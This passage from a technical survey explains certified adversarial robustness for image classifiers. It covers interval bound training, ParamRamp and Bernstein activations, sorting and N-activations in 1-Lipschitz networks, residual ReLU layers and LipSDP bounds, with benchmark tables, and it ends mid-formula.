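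IBP training computes the loss from worst-case scores, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all others. It usually combines this worst-case loss with the ordinary loss and gradually raises the perturbation size from zero. Gradient descent then changes the weights both to narrow the bounds and to classify the images.

A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation interval lies below zero is called dead. It outputs exactly 0, so its output interval has no width. A neuron whose interval lies above zero passes on the full width. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to narrow the bounds, and training switches off many of them. Using the penalties without batch normalisation, Shi and colleagues found that 91% of neurons were dead and only 7% were always on. Adding batch normalisation changed these figures to 76% and 21%, and raised certified accuracy from 30.1% to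 34.4%. Batch normalisation also makes training easier in other ways, so the balance of neurons may explain only part of the gain.

Dead neurons block both perturbations and useful information. Their slope is zero, so no gradient passes through them, which makes them hard to reactivate during training.

They also leave linear relaxation little to improve, because both lines for a dead neuron are already exact. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in a normally trained network, while most were dead after IBP training. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, plain interval bounds certified 29.9% of images at 8/255, and a faster variant of CROWN with the best choice of lines certified 30.0%.

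With CROWN's usual adaptive rule, the same variant certified almost nothing (0.01%). Its average lower bound on the margin was about −150,000, compared with 2.1 for plain intervals. The rule often gives an unstable neuron a lower line of slope 1. On [−1, 3], that line falls to −1, whereas the interval lower bound stays at 0. IBP training had fitted the weights to the interval bound. Lyu and colleagues proved that CROWN is never looser than IBP if each of its lines is at least as tight as IBP's constant bounds over the whole interval. For an unstable ReLU neuron, this requires a lower slope of 0. On normally trained networks, the adaptive rule usually gives tighter bounds.

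Interval bounds are fast enough to compute a certified radius for every image during training. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) finds this radius in two to four search steps and trains each image at its own radius. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 75% standard accuracy, this raised the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the largest radius considered.

### ParamRamp: a second flat region

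A dead ReLU neuron always outputs 0, so many dead neurons carry little information. Lyu and colleagues designed ParamRamp to give neurons a second flat region. It is a leaky ReLU, with a small slope η below zero and slope 1 above it, that flattens again at a point r. With η = 0 and r = 1, it maps all of [−3, −2] to 0 and all of [2, 3] to 1, so both output intervals have zero width. A neuron can therefore block perturbations for two groups of images and still give the groups different outputs.

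Lyu and colleagues learn a separate bending point r for each neuron. Training can still adjust r when the neuron is in the upper flat region, because the output there depends on r. They do not learn the small slope η, but either fix it at 0 or 0.01, or lower it from 0.01 to 0 during training. Lowering it lets gradients pass through the flat regions at first and makes those regions exactly flat by the end.

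The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, measured with plain interval bounds. The paper reports verified error, which is 100 minus the certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is a training method that starts with tighter linear bounds and gradually switches to interval bounds.

| Activation | IBP, 2/255 | IBP, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.8 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 33.1 |
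| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 48.0 | 31.0 | 53.3 | 31.5 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope lowered to 0 | 46.2 | 31.7 | 53.2 | 27.7 |
| ParamRamp, η = 0 | 46.9 | 31.1 | 54.3 | 34.8 |
| ParamRamp, η = 0.01 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 53.8 | 34.0 |
| ParamRamp, η lowered to 0 | 52.2 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 34.8 |

The largest gain over ReLU is 7.4 percentage points, for IBP training at a perturbation size of 2/255. A leaky ReLU, which has no second flat region, gains 3.2 points in the same setting. With CROWN-IBP at the same perturbation size, the best ParamRamp network gains only 0.3 points. The ReLU figures come from earlier papers, so differences between training runs may also contribute to these gains.

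ParamRamp changed the networks' actual robustness as well as the tightness of the bounds. With IBP training at 8/255, accuracy under the PGD attack rose from 31.3% to 39.6%, while certified accuracy rose from 29.2% to 32.7%. The gap between the two widened, so the intervals certify a smaller share of the ParamRamp network's apparent robustness. On MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.4, certified accuracy rose from 85.2% to 89.1% with IBP and from 87.9% to 89.3% with CROWN-IBP.

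Plain ReLU networks achieve similar results when they are trained better. Shi and colleagues' best run reached 35.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes through the training data. ParamRamp's best result was 34.9% after 3,200 passes, using slightly tighter bounds than those in the table. On MNIST, the best figures were 89.2% for ReLU and 89.4% for ParamRamp. The network architectures differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the activation, but much of ParamRamp's advantage over older ReLU results seems to come from problems in how the older networks were trained.

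### Activations whose coefficients bound their output

ParamRamp has one adjustable number per neuron. Khedr and Shoukry (2024), in *DeepBern-Nets*, let training determine the entire curve, using polynomials in a form that makes their range easy to bound. On an interval [l, u], let t = (x − l)/(u − l) be the position of x on a scale from 0 to 1. A Bernstein activation of degree n is

σ(x) = Σ c_k · C(n, k) · t^k · (1 − t)^(n−k), for k from 0 to n,

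where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient and training learns the coefficients c_0 to c_n. The factors that multiply the coefficients are never negative and always add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and can't leave the range between the smallest and the largest. This holds even if the curve rises and falls several times.

For example, x² has Bernstein coefficients 1, −1 and 1 on [−1, 1]. These give the output range [−1, 1], although the true range is [0, 1]. Converting the coefficients to a smaller interval gives a tighter bound. On [a, b], the coefficients are a², ab and b². For [0.5, 0.7] they are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.49, which give the exact range. For [−0.1, 0.1] they give [−0.01, 0.01], so the lower bound is too low by only 0.01.

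The conversion repeatedly averages neighbouring coefficients and takes about n² steps. An ordinary interval calculation would bound each term of the formula separately and add the results. For x² on [0.5, 0.7], that gives [0.16, 0.56], which loses precision much as splitting Mish does.

Each polynomial is defined on an interval [l, u]. Khedr and Shoukry compute these intervals by propagating interval bounds for the whole input domain, such as all images with brightness between 0 and 1, through the layers, and they update and store the intervals at each training step. To certify an image, their method, Bern-IBP, computes the much smaller intervals that the perturbation allows and converts the polynomials' coefficients to these smaller intervals.

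Polynomial activations often make training unstable because their slopes can become very large. In Bernstein form, the slope never exceeds n/(u − l) times the largest difference between neighbouring coefficients, so penalising large coefficients helps control it. Khedr and Shoukry give the limit as 2n times the largest absolute coefficient, without dividing by u − l, which is guaranteed to hold only when u − l is at least 1.

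They first tested networks trained on adversarial examples, which interval bounds usually fail to certify. Ordinary interval bounds certified no images for any of their networks. At a perturbation size of 0.1, Bern-IBP certified 65% and 72% of images for two MNIST networks, and PGD attacks showed that at most 75% and 79% were robust. The gap between certified accuracy and the upper bound from the attack was much larger in other tests. One MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 56% and an upper bound of 91% at 0.03, and the largest CIFAR-10 network, with 1.2 million parameters, had 15% and 37% at 2/255.

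Certified accuracy is sometimes higher for larger perturbations. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, it rises from 27.7% at 1/255 to 33.5% at 2/255, and the attack bound also rises. This can't happen with a single network, because any image that is robust at 2/255 is also robust at 1/255. The rows probably describe networks trained separately for each perturbation size, so they don't show how certified accuracy falls with perturbation size in any one network.

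Khedr and Shoukry also used Bern-IBP during training and compared the results with the best ReLU results from an existing benchmark. The next table gives certified accuracy in percent, averaged over the three fully connected and the three convolutional architectures.

| Data and perturbation size | Fully connected, Bernstein | Fully connected, ReLU | Convolutional, Bernstein | Convolutional, ReLU |
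|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 46.3 | 33.7 | 77.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 34.0 | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.3 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.7 |

Bernstein activations did better in fully connected networks but worse in convolutional ones, which had higher certified accuracy with either activation. The Bernstein networks also had an extra setting to tune, the polynomial degree. Computing the intervals during training took between 0.2 and 5 times as long as the rest of the training.

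Recent work on these activations has moved towards other questions. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues, 2026) compares how many parameters different activations need. On a particle physics dataset, a Bernstein network with 2,226 parameters did better than a ReLU network with 9.8 million. The Bernstein network had 16 neurons per layer instead of 256. Interval growth increases with the square root of the width, so narrower layers could also slow it, but that would need testing on certified networks. *BernBRS* (2026) uses the coefficient bounds for backward reachability, which determines which starting points can lead to a given outcome.

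### What interval bounds can prove in principle

ParamRamp and Bernstein activations make it easier to find networks with tight interval bounds. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues proved in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2022) that such networks exist for a broad class of activations. For any continuous function on a bounded domain and any error above zero, there is a network whose interval bounds match the function's true range to within that error on every box of inputs in the domain.

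The activation only has to be usable as a building block for an increasing function that levels off on both sides. Sigmoid and tanh already have this shape. ReLU can produce it in two steps:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

A ReLU network can use an extra layer to add a second flat region, building a function that is 0 below x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. This is ParamRamp with η = 0 and r = 1. Interval bounds are exact for this function because each step in computing it is monotonic and depends on only one number.

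*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) seems to contradict this. It proves that even for a classification problem with just three points, for every network there is some achievable robustness property that interval bounds cannot prove.

A small example shows how both theorems can be true. Take the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, and suppose that a positive output is correct for 0 and a negative output for the other two. Since neighbouring points are 2 apart, a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. One such network is

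f(x) = 1 − K·ReLU(x − a) − K·ReLU(−x − a), with a = 1 − 1/K.

The network's output is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so it classifies all three points robustly at every radius below 1. Interval bounds prove this for −2 and 2. Around 0, however, they subtract the largest value of each ReLU term, although x can't be near both ends of the interval at once. They therefore prove robustness at 0 only up to a radius of 1 − 1/(2K), which is 0.95 for K = 10 and 0.995 for K = 100.

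For any radius below 1, interval bounds can certify a network with a large enough K. But once K is fixed, they cannot certify some radii just below 1. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows a different network for each level of precision, whereas the impossibility theorem states that, for a fixed network, there is some property that interval bounds cannot prove.

The example also shows that a flat region can help interval bounds more than a Lipschitz bound. For K = 10, the output at 0 is 1 and the maximum slope is 10, so a global Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of only 0.1. Interval bounds certify 0.95 because the network is flat between −0.9 and 0.9.

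Mirman and colleagues proved a stronger limit for networks with a single hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof at that radius. This happens with ReLU because a neuron keeps its slope once it has switched on. Other neurons have to cancel this slope when the function turns, but interval bounds add the absolute values of the slopes, so they don't cancel in the bounds. Steep sigmoid neurons level off by themselves, so one hidden layer of them is enough for points on a line.

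### Certified training in 2026

The best current methods for ReLU networks use interval bounds to shape training but not for the final proof. A typical loss is

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

The attack term underestimates the worst-case loss and the interval term overestimates it. A small α keeps more of the network's accuracy, and a complete verifier then proves robustness in cases where plain intervals would fail to. Training with tighter linear relaxations usually gives worse results than training with loose intervals. One explanation is that tighter bounds can jump as the weights change, which makes them harder to optimise.

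*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares seven current methods, including its own, AD-CERT, which replaces the usual attack term with a comparison to a teacher network already trained on adversarial examples. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for five of the methods. MTL-IBP uses the loss above, and CC-DIST also learns from a teacher but matches the teacher's internal features. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

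| Method | Activation | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ReLU | 93.8 | 56.0 | 35.3 | 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | ReLU | 93.9 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | ReLU | – | 64.6 | 35.5 | 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | ReLU | 94.0 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 28.2 |
| SortNet | sorting | 93.4 | 56.9 | 40.4 | 18.2 |

Changing the loss has helped mainly at small perturbations. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is nine percentage points higher than plain IBP's. At 8/255, it is only half a point higher, and less than one point above the best ReLU result Shi and colleagues reported in 2021.

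Certifiability also still requires giving up a lot of accuracy at 8/255. The AD-CERT teacher has a standard accuracy of 73.6% and an accuracy of 42.0% under a strong set of attacks. However, Melis and colleagues tried the verifier on ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them. The AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 35.8%, close to its 36.7% accuracy under attack, but its standard accuracy is only 53.7%.

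Six of the seven methods use ReLU and differ mainly in their training loss. The seventh, SortNet, is a 1-Lipschitz network that uses sorting in place of ReLU. It leads by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but is well behind the best ReLU networks at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. SortNet also changes the rest of the architecture, so these results don't isolate the effect of sorting.

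## Sorting activations in networks with Lipschitz constant one

SortNet is one of many 1-Lipschitz networks, whose layers cannot increase the size of a perturbation. Most of these networks use the ℓ2 norm, for which the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

In an ordinary network, flatter activations can lower the Lipschitz constant L and so raise the certified radius. In a 1-Lipschitz network, however, the formula always divides the margin by one, so a layer that shrinks the differences between inputs lowers the margin, and no decrease in L offsets the loss.

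Suppose the sign of a single score F decides between two classes. If F is 1-Lipschitz, the prediction at x cannot change within a distance of |F(x)|. The largest valid radius is the distance to the decision boundary, and Brau and colleagues point out that this distance has a gradient of length one almost everywhere. A score with a shorter gradient grows more slowly than the distance, so it certifies a radius smaller than the largest valid one.

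### The absolute value with norm-one layers

The loss is easy to calculate for a network that decides whether a single input x satisfies |x| > 1. At x = 3, the nearest decision boundary is 2 away. The score |x| − 1 would certify that radius. To produce this score, the network must compute |x| using layers whose weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most one.

Two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer's weights, 1 and −1, form a matrix with spectral norm √2, and so do the second layer's weights, 1 and 1. Dividing both matrices by √2 brings their norms down to one but reduces the output to |x|/2. For a decision boundary at |x| = 1, the best score is then |x|/2 − 1/2. At x = 3 the score is 1, which certifies a radius of 1, half the true distance to the boundary. Adding neurons to the hidden layer doesn't help, because the slopes far to the left and right of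 zero come from different neurons, and limiting each layer's norm to one limits the sum of the slopes' absolute values to one.

The MaxMin activation takes two numbers and returns the larger, then the smaller. With the same first layer, it receives x/√2 and −x/√2 and returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. A second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines these into exactly |x|. The score at x = 3 is now 2, so the margin and the certified radius are both twice as large as with ReLU.

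Adding layers recovers part of the loss. Two hidden ReLU layers can reach 0.56|x|. On a bounded range of inputs, a hundred layers of two neurons each can bend the line gradually until its slope is 1 on one side of zero and −0.95 on the other. However, no finite number of ReLU layers gives |x| exactly.

### Why monotone activations become linear

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves a theorem about networks whose weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most one and whose activation acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most one. If the output of such a network has a gradient of length one almost everywhere, the network is linear.

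The proof works backwards from the output. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so for its length to be one, no layer may shorten it either. If w_i are the weights of the output neuron and s_i are the local slopes of the neurons before it, this requires

Σ w_i² (1 − s_i²) = 0.

Every neuron with a nonzero weight must therefore have slope 1 for almost every input. Its activation can only add a constant, so the last two linear layers merge into one, and the same argument applies to the layer before. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all meet the theorem's conditions. The absolute value doesn't, because it decreases with slope −1 for negative inputs.

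A layer has gradient norm preservation if the gradient keeps its length when it passes backward through the layer. A network can achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and an activation whose Jacobian is also orthogonal. This also helps training, because the gradient reaches the early layers without shrinking.

ReLU networks under a norm limit have to give up some nonlinearity to keep a steep slope. In an MNIST experiment that limited the total gain to 10, a ReLU network's gain at the training images stayed closer to 8, while a sorting network's gain came much closer to the limit. In the most tightly limited ReLU networks, about a tenth of the neurons were on for every training image, so they added no nonlinearity.

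### GroupSort and its approximation theorem

GroupSort divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin is the version with groups of two, and FullSort puts the whole layer in one group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so for almost every input the Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. GroupSort is still nonlinear because the permutation depends on the input. A neuron's output depends on the other members of its group, so Lipschitz bounds that assume a separate slope for each neuron must be modified.

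Group size doesn't affect which functions a network can represent. Repeated MaxMin layers can sort a whole layer by swapping neighbours, and FullSort can reproduce MaxMin if large constants added to the inputs keep the pairs from mixing when sorted. FullSort can represent some functions with fewer layers but is often harder to train.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that MaxMin networks can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired, with distance between inputs measured in ℓ2 or another ℓp norm. The theorem requires each first-layer neuron's weighted sum to be 1-Lipschitz by itself, and the absolute weights into each neuron in later layers to add up to at most one. It doesn't use spectral norms for the weights, even when the input distance is ℓ2.

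The proof runs two networks f and g side by side and sorts their outputs, which yields max(f, g) and min(f, g). A set of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if it contains all such maxima and minima and can match any two values compatible with a slope of one. But running networks side by side can break a spectral-norm limit. If each network begins by copying x into one neuron, each first layer has norm 1, but the combined layer has norm √2. The theorem therefore leaves open whether MaxMin networks with spectral-norm limits, the kind that most ℓ2 certificates use, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

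### Experiments that change only the activation

The clearest comparison between ReLU and sorting uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the largest difference a 1-Lipschitz function can produce between its average outputs on the two distributions. A 1-Lipschitz network that cannot represent the function that achieves this difference therefore underestimates the distance. In the test below, that function is a cone with slope one, and the distance is 1. Maxout returns only the largest number in each group.

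| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear layers also matter. Each estimate of the distance between generated and real MNIST digits is a lower bound, so higher is better. ReLU gave 0.95 when only the spectral norm of each weight matrix was limited to one, and 1.40 when the matrices were orthogonal. MaxMin gave 1.36 and 2.16, respectively. Making the matrices orthogonal helped about as much as replacing ReLU with MaxMin.

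These tests favour sorting because the best function has slope one almost everywhere, a property that a good classifier doesn't need. In an MNIST classification experiment with ℓ∞ certificates, MaxMin networks still had higher standard accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks.

Later experiments mostly compare norm-preserving activations with one another. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced the Householder activation, which has a trainable unit vector v. It leaves a pair of pre-activations z unchanged if v·z is positive and otherwise reflects it to z − 2(v·z)v. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two numbers, so the activation is MaxMin. Training can set a different line of reflection for each pair.

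*Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves that, on bounded inputs, 1-Lipschitz networks with absolute value, GroupSort or Householder activations represent the same functions. Networks with a ReLU variant whose slope on negative inputs can take any value from −1 to 1 also represent these functions, since a slope of −1 turns the variant into the absolute value. Plain ReLU networks represent only some of them.

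Any gain from Householder activations over MaxMin must therefore come from easier training or a more compact network. On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues combined the activation with a training term that rewards large certified radii. In a 15-layer network, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 was 5.8 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, but this figure doesn't show how much the activation contributed. On CIFAR-100, a change unrelated to the activation, dropping the requirement that the last layer be orthogonal, raised certified accuracy by 4.7 points at a radius of 36/255.

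### A function that MaxMin cannot represent

Because these activations represent the same functions, they also share the same limits. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function of one variable that none of them can represent if every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. It is shaped like the letter N:

- x + 1 for x ≤ −1/2
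- −x for x between −1/2 and 1/2
- x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2.

The proof starts with the first neuron that bends the line with an absolute value. This neuron bends it at a point x₀, and its pre-activation has slope θ. Two inputs at equal distances on either side of x₀ give this neuron the same output, so only the remaining neurons can tell them apart. If the inputs are δ apart, their representations are therefore at most δ√(1 − θ²) apart, and later layers cannot increase that distance. But the N-function's values at these inputs differ by almost δ when δ is large, so the network cannot compute the N-function. The same proof covers MaxMin, because MaxMin is an absolute value between two rotations.

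This rules out an exact match over the whole line. Prach and Lampert trained networks with three layers of 40 neurons on the interval from −3 to 3, and both MaxMin and the absolute value gave a visibly wrong curve. Deeper networks might come closer on a bounded interval, as they do for ReLU and |x|.

### Learned splines and the N-activation

An activation with three straight pieces avoids the problem. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves that no 1-Lipschitz activation acting on each neuron separately lets a network with the same weight limits approximate a larger class of functions than trainable linear splines (piecewise linear functions) with at least three pieces. With spectral-norm limits, these splines are also at least as expressive as GroupSort.

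Ducotterd and colleagues developed a way to train 1-Lipschitz linear splines as activations. They describe each activation by its values c_k at points spaced T apart, with straight lines in between. The slope of each piece is (c_(k+1) − c_k)/T, so the activation is 1-Lipschitz if neighbouring values never differ by more than T. A projection enforces this limit during training. The method starts with many pieces, and a penalty on changes of slope then removes unnecessary bends. The splines clearly outperformed other 1-Lipschitz activations in image reconstruction, and at least matched them in function fitting and Wasserstein estimation. The paper didn't report certified accuracy.

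Prach and Lampert considered general splines difficult to train, since Ducotterd and colleagues' method needs three learning rates and additional loss terms. Their N-activation has only two trainable numbers, θ₁ and θ₂. If a is the smaller and b the larger, it is

- x − 2a for x ≤ a
- −x for x between a and b
- x − 2b for x ≥ b.

The N-activation's slope is always 1 or −1, so no neuron shrinks the gradient. The activation is the identity when a = b = 0, and it is the absolute value on any bounded range when b = 0 and a is sufficiently negative. Prach and Lampert prove that N-activation networks of width two can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable with finitely many pieces. They do not prove this for functions of several variables.

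They then replaced MaxMin with the N-activation in convolutional networks with three kinds of 1-Lipschitz layers. AOL rescales a weight matrix so that it can't lengthen any vector, SOC builds an orthogonal convolution from a matrix exponential, and CPL is a residual layer that already contains a ReLU. The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Data | AOL, MaxMin | AOL, N | CPL, MaxMin | CPL, N | SOC, MaxMin | SOC, N |
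|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.6 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 30.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 20.8 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 18.1 |

The N-activation did better in seven of the nine settings, but the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points. Prach and Lampert had hoped for a larger gain, because 1-Lipschitz networks usually fit even their training data poorly. They conclude that a lack of expressiveness in the activation may not be what limits these networks in practice.

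The starting values of θ₁ and θ₂ made a much larger difference. The results above come from networks in which half the neurons started with the absolute value function and half with the identity, which is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. When every neuron started with the identity, certified accuracy for AOL on CIFAR-10 fell from 60.7% to 51.2%, although training could in principle have reached the same activations.

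### The absolute value in LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use an even simpler activation, β-Abs, which replaces a share β of a layer's pre-activations with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slopes are again 1 or −1, and it suits graphics processors because it needs no sorting or pairing.

With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MaxMin. For a pair x₁ and x₂, an orthogonal matrix can compute (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and then reversing the rotation gives

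(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 and (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2,

which are the maximum and the minimum. For the pair (1, 3), the rotated values are −√2 and 2√2. Changing −√2 to √2 and rotating back gives (3, 1). The orthogonal layers before and after the activation can absorb both rotations.

Unlike MaxMin, β-Abs has an adjustable share of nonlinear neurons. Hu and colleagues changed only the activation in a network with 256 million parameters and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

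| Activation | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 72.9 | 43.8 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 72.5 | 43.2 |

The best setting beats MaxMin by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. About half of that gain already appears at β = 0.5, where the two activations have the same expressive power, so that half must come from differences in training or from chance. At β = 1, no neuron passes its input through unchanged, and the advantage disappears. Hu and colleagues report one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

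### ReLU inside a residual layer

The case against ReLU assumes that a layer outputs the ReLU values themselves. A residual layer adds a correction to its input instead, and this changes what a slope of zero does. The 1-Lipschitz version is

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖².

The layer's Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the ReLU slopes. All the eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix lie between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot lengthen a perturbation.

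A neuron that is off subtracts nothing, so a perturbation passes through at full size. If τ = 2 and the layer has a single neuron whose weight vector w has length one, then when the neuron is on, the layer reflects the perturbation in the line or plane perpendicular to w. ReLU's slopes of 0 and 1 become slopes of 1 and −1 along w. With one input and w = 1, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, without the factor of 1/2 that limited the ReLU pair. With w = (−1, 1)/√2, it computes MaxMin, and other choices of w give the Householder activation.

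Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use this to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact (closed and bounded) set. Like the theorem for GroupSort, the proof relies on the networks being able to compute maxima and minima. The residual layers can have any width and the network any depth.

The theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't separately limit the norm of the input layer. Existing implementations limit that norm to one, so Murari and colleagues' proof doesn't cover them. Their second theorem closes this gap with a new architecture that has explicit limits on every layer and needs only three more neurons per layer than there are inputs. The architecture adds linear maps between the residual layers. These maps are not all 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, but the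 whole network is.

That freedom also explains why the theorems don't contradict Prach and Lampert's result. The N-function equals

max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1),

so residual ReLU layers can compute it exactly from three copies of x, one with its sign reversed. But an input layer that makes these copies has spectral norm √3. The N-function is therefore out of reach if every layer has to be 1-Lipschitz, and within reach if only the whole network does.

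CPL and SLL layers both have the residual form. CPL sets τ to its maximum, 2/‖W‖², while SLL replaces this single number with a separate scale for each neuron. With several neurons, the layer preserves length exactly only if the weight vectors are suitably aligned. For example, in a CPL layer with all neurons on, moving the input along a direction that W stretches by 1/√2 of its maximum doesn't change the output. Hu and colleagues note that in experiments, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training, so they may shrink lengths only slightly in practice.

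Prach and Lampert's starting-value test also supports the residual form. With CPL layers, starting every N-activation as the identity gave 63.0% certified accuracy, the same as starting half of them as absolute values. The same change had lowered the AOL network's certified accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. The ReLU inside each CPL layer already provided the nonlinearity that the AOL network lacked at the start of training.

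### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent ℓ2 results for 1-Lipschitz networks come from BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, and from LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues compare both with earlier networks, and the table shows their figures for CIFAR-10 without extra training data.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
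|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, 2022 | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| SLL, 2023 | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

SLL, which uses residual ReLU layers, has much lower certified accuracy than the LipNeXt networks at the small radius but higher than both at 108/255. ReLU can therefore be competitive in a 1-Lipschitz network when it is part of a residual layer. The comparison doesn't show which activation is better, because SLL's standard accuracy is much lower and the architectures and training methods also differ.

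Training on images from a generative model raises these figures further. BRONet then reaches 78.3% at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and 49.1% on CIFAR-100, and a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reaches 81.7% and 55.2%. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, BRONet reaches 40.7% with generated images, and a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reaches 41.2% without them.

The activation accounts for little of this progress. With MaxMin, the larger LipNeXt network in the table would still reach 72.7%, two percentage points more than BRONet. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters gained 2 points at 36/255, and adding generated images gained another 6. Removing the operation that shifts information between neighbouring image positions lowered certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%.

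## Lipschitz bounds computed from the range of slopes

A 1-Lipschitz network has a known Lipschitz constant by design. For any other network, a verifier has to bound the constant after training, and the product of the layers' constants is often far larger than the network's true constant. One reason is that the product uses only the activation's steepest slope. A bound that also uses the lowest slope can rule out combinations of slopes that the product allows.

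### A quadratic inequality for each neuron

An activation is slope-restricted on [α, β] if every chord of its graph has a slope between α and β. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) note that this range is [0, 1] for ReLU and tanh and [0, 1/4] for sigmoid. The ranges for GELU and Swish start slightly below zero, at −0.13 and −0.10, because both curves fall before they rise.

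Suppose a perturbation changes a neuron's pre-activation by p and its output by e. The output change then lies between αp and βp, which gives

(e − αp)(βp − e) ≥ 0.

Both factors are nonnegative when p is positive and nonpositive when p is negative. For ReLU and tanh the inequality simplifies to e(p − e) ≥ 0, which means that any change e in the output has the same sign as the change p in the pre-activation and is no larger in magnitude.

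### Combining the inequalities in LipSDP

LipSDP turns these inequalities into a bound for a whole network. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. In a network with one hidden layer, an input change δ changes the pre-activations by p = W₁δ, the neurons' outputs by a vector e, and the scores by W₂e. For slopes in [0, 1], LipSDP searches for a number ρ and a multiplier t_i ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

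‖W₂e‖² + 2 Σ t_i e_i (p_i − e_i) ≤ ρ‖δ‖²

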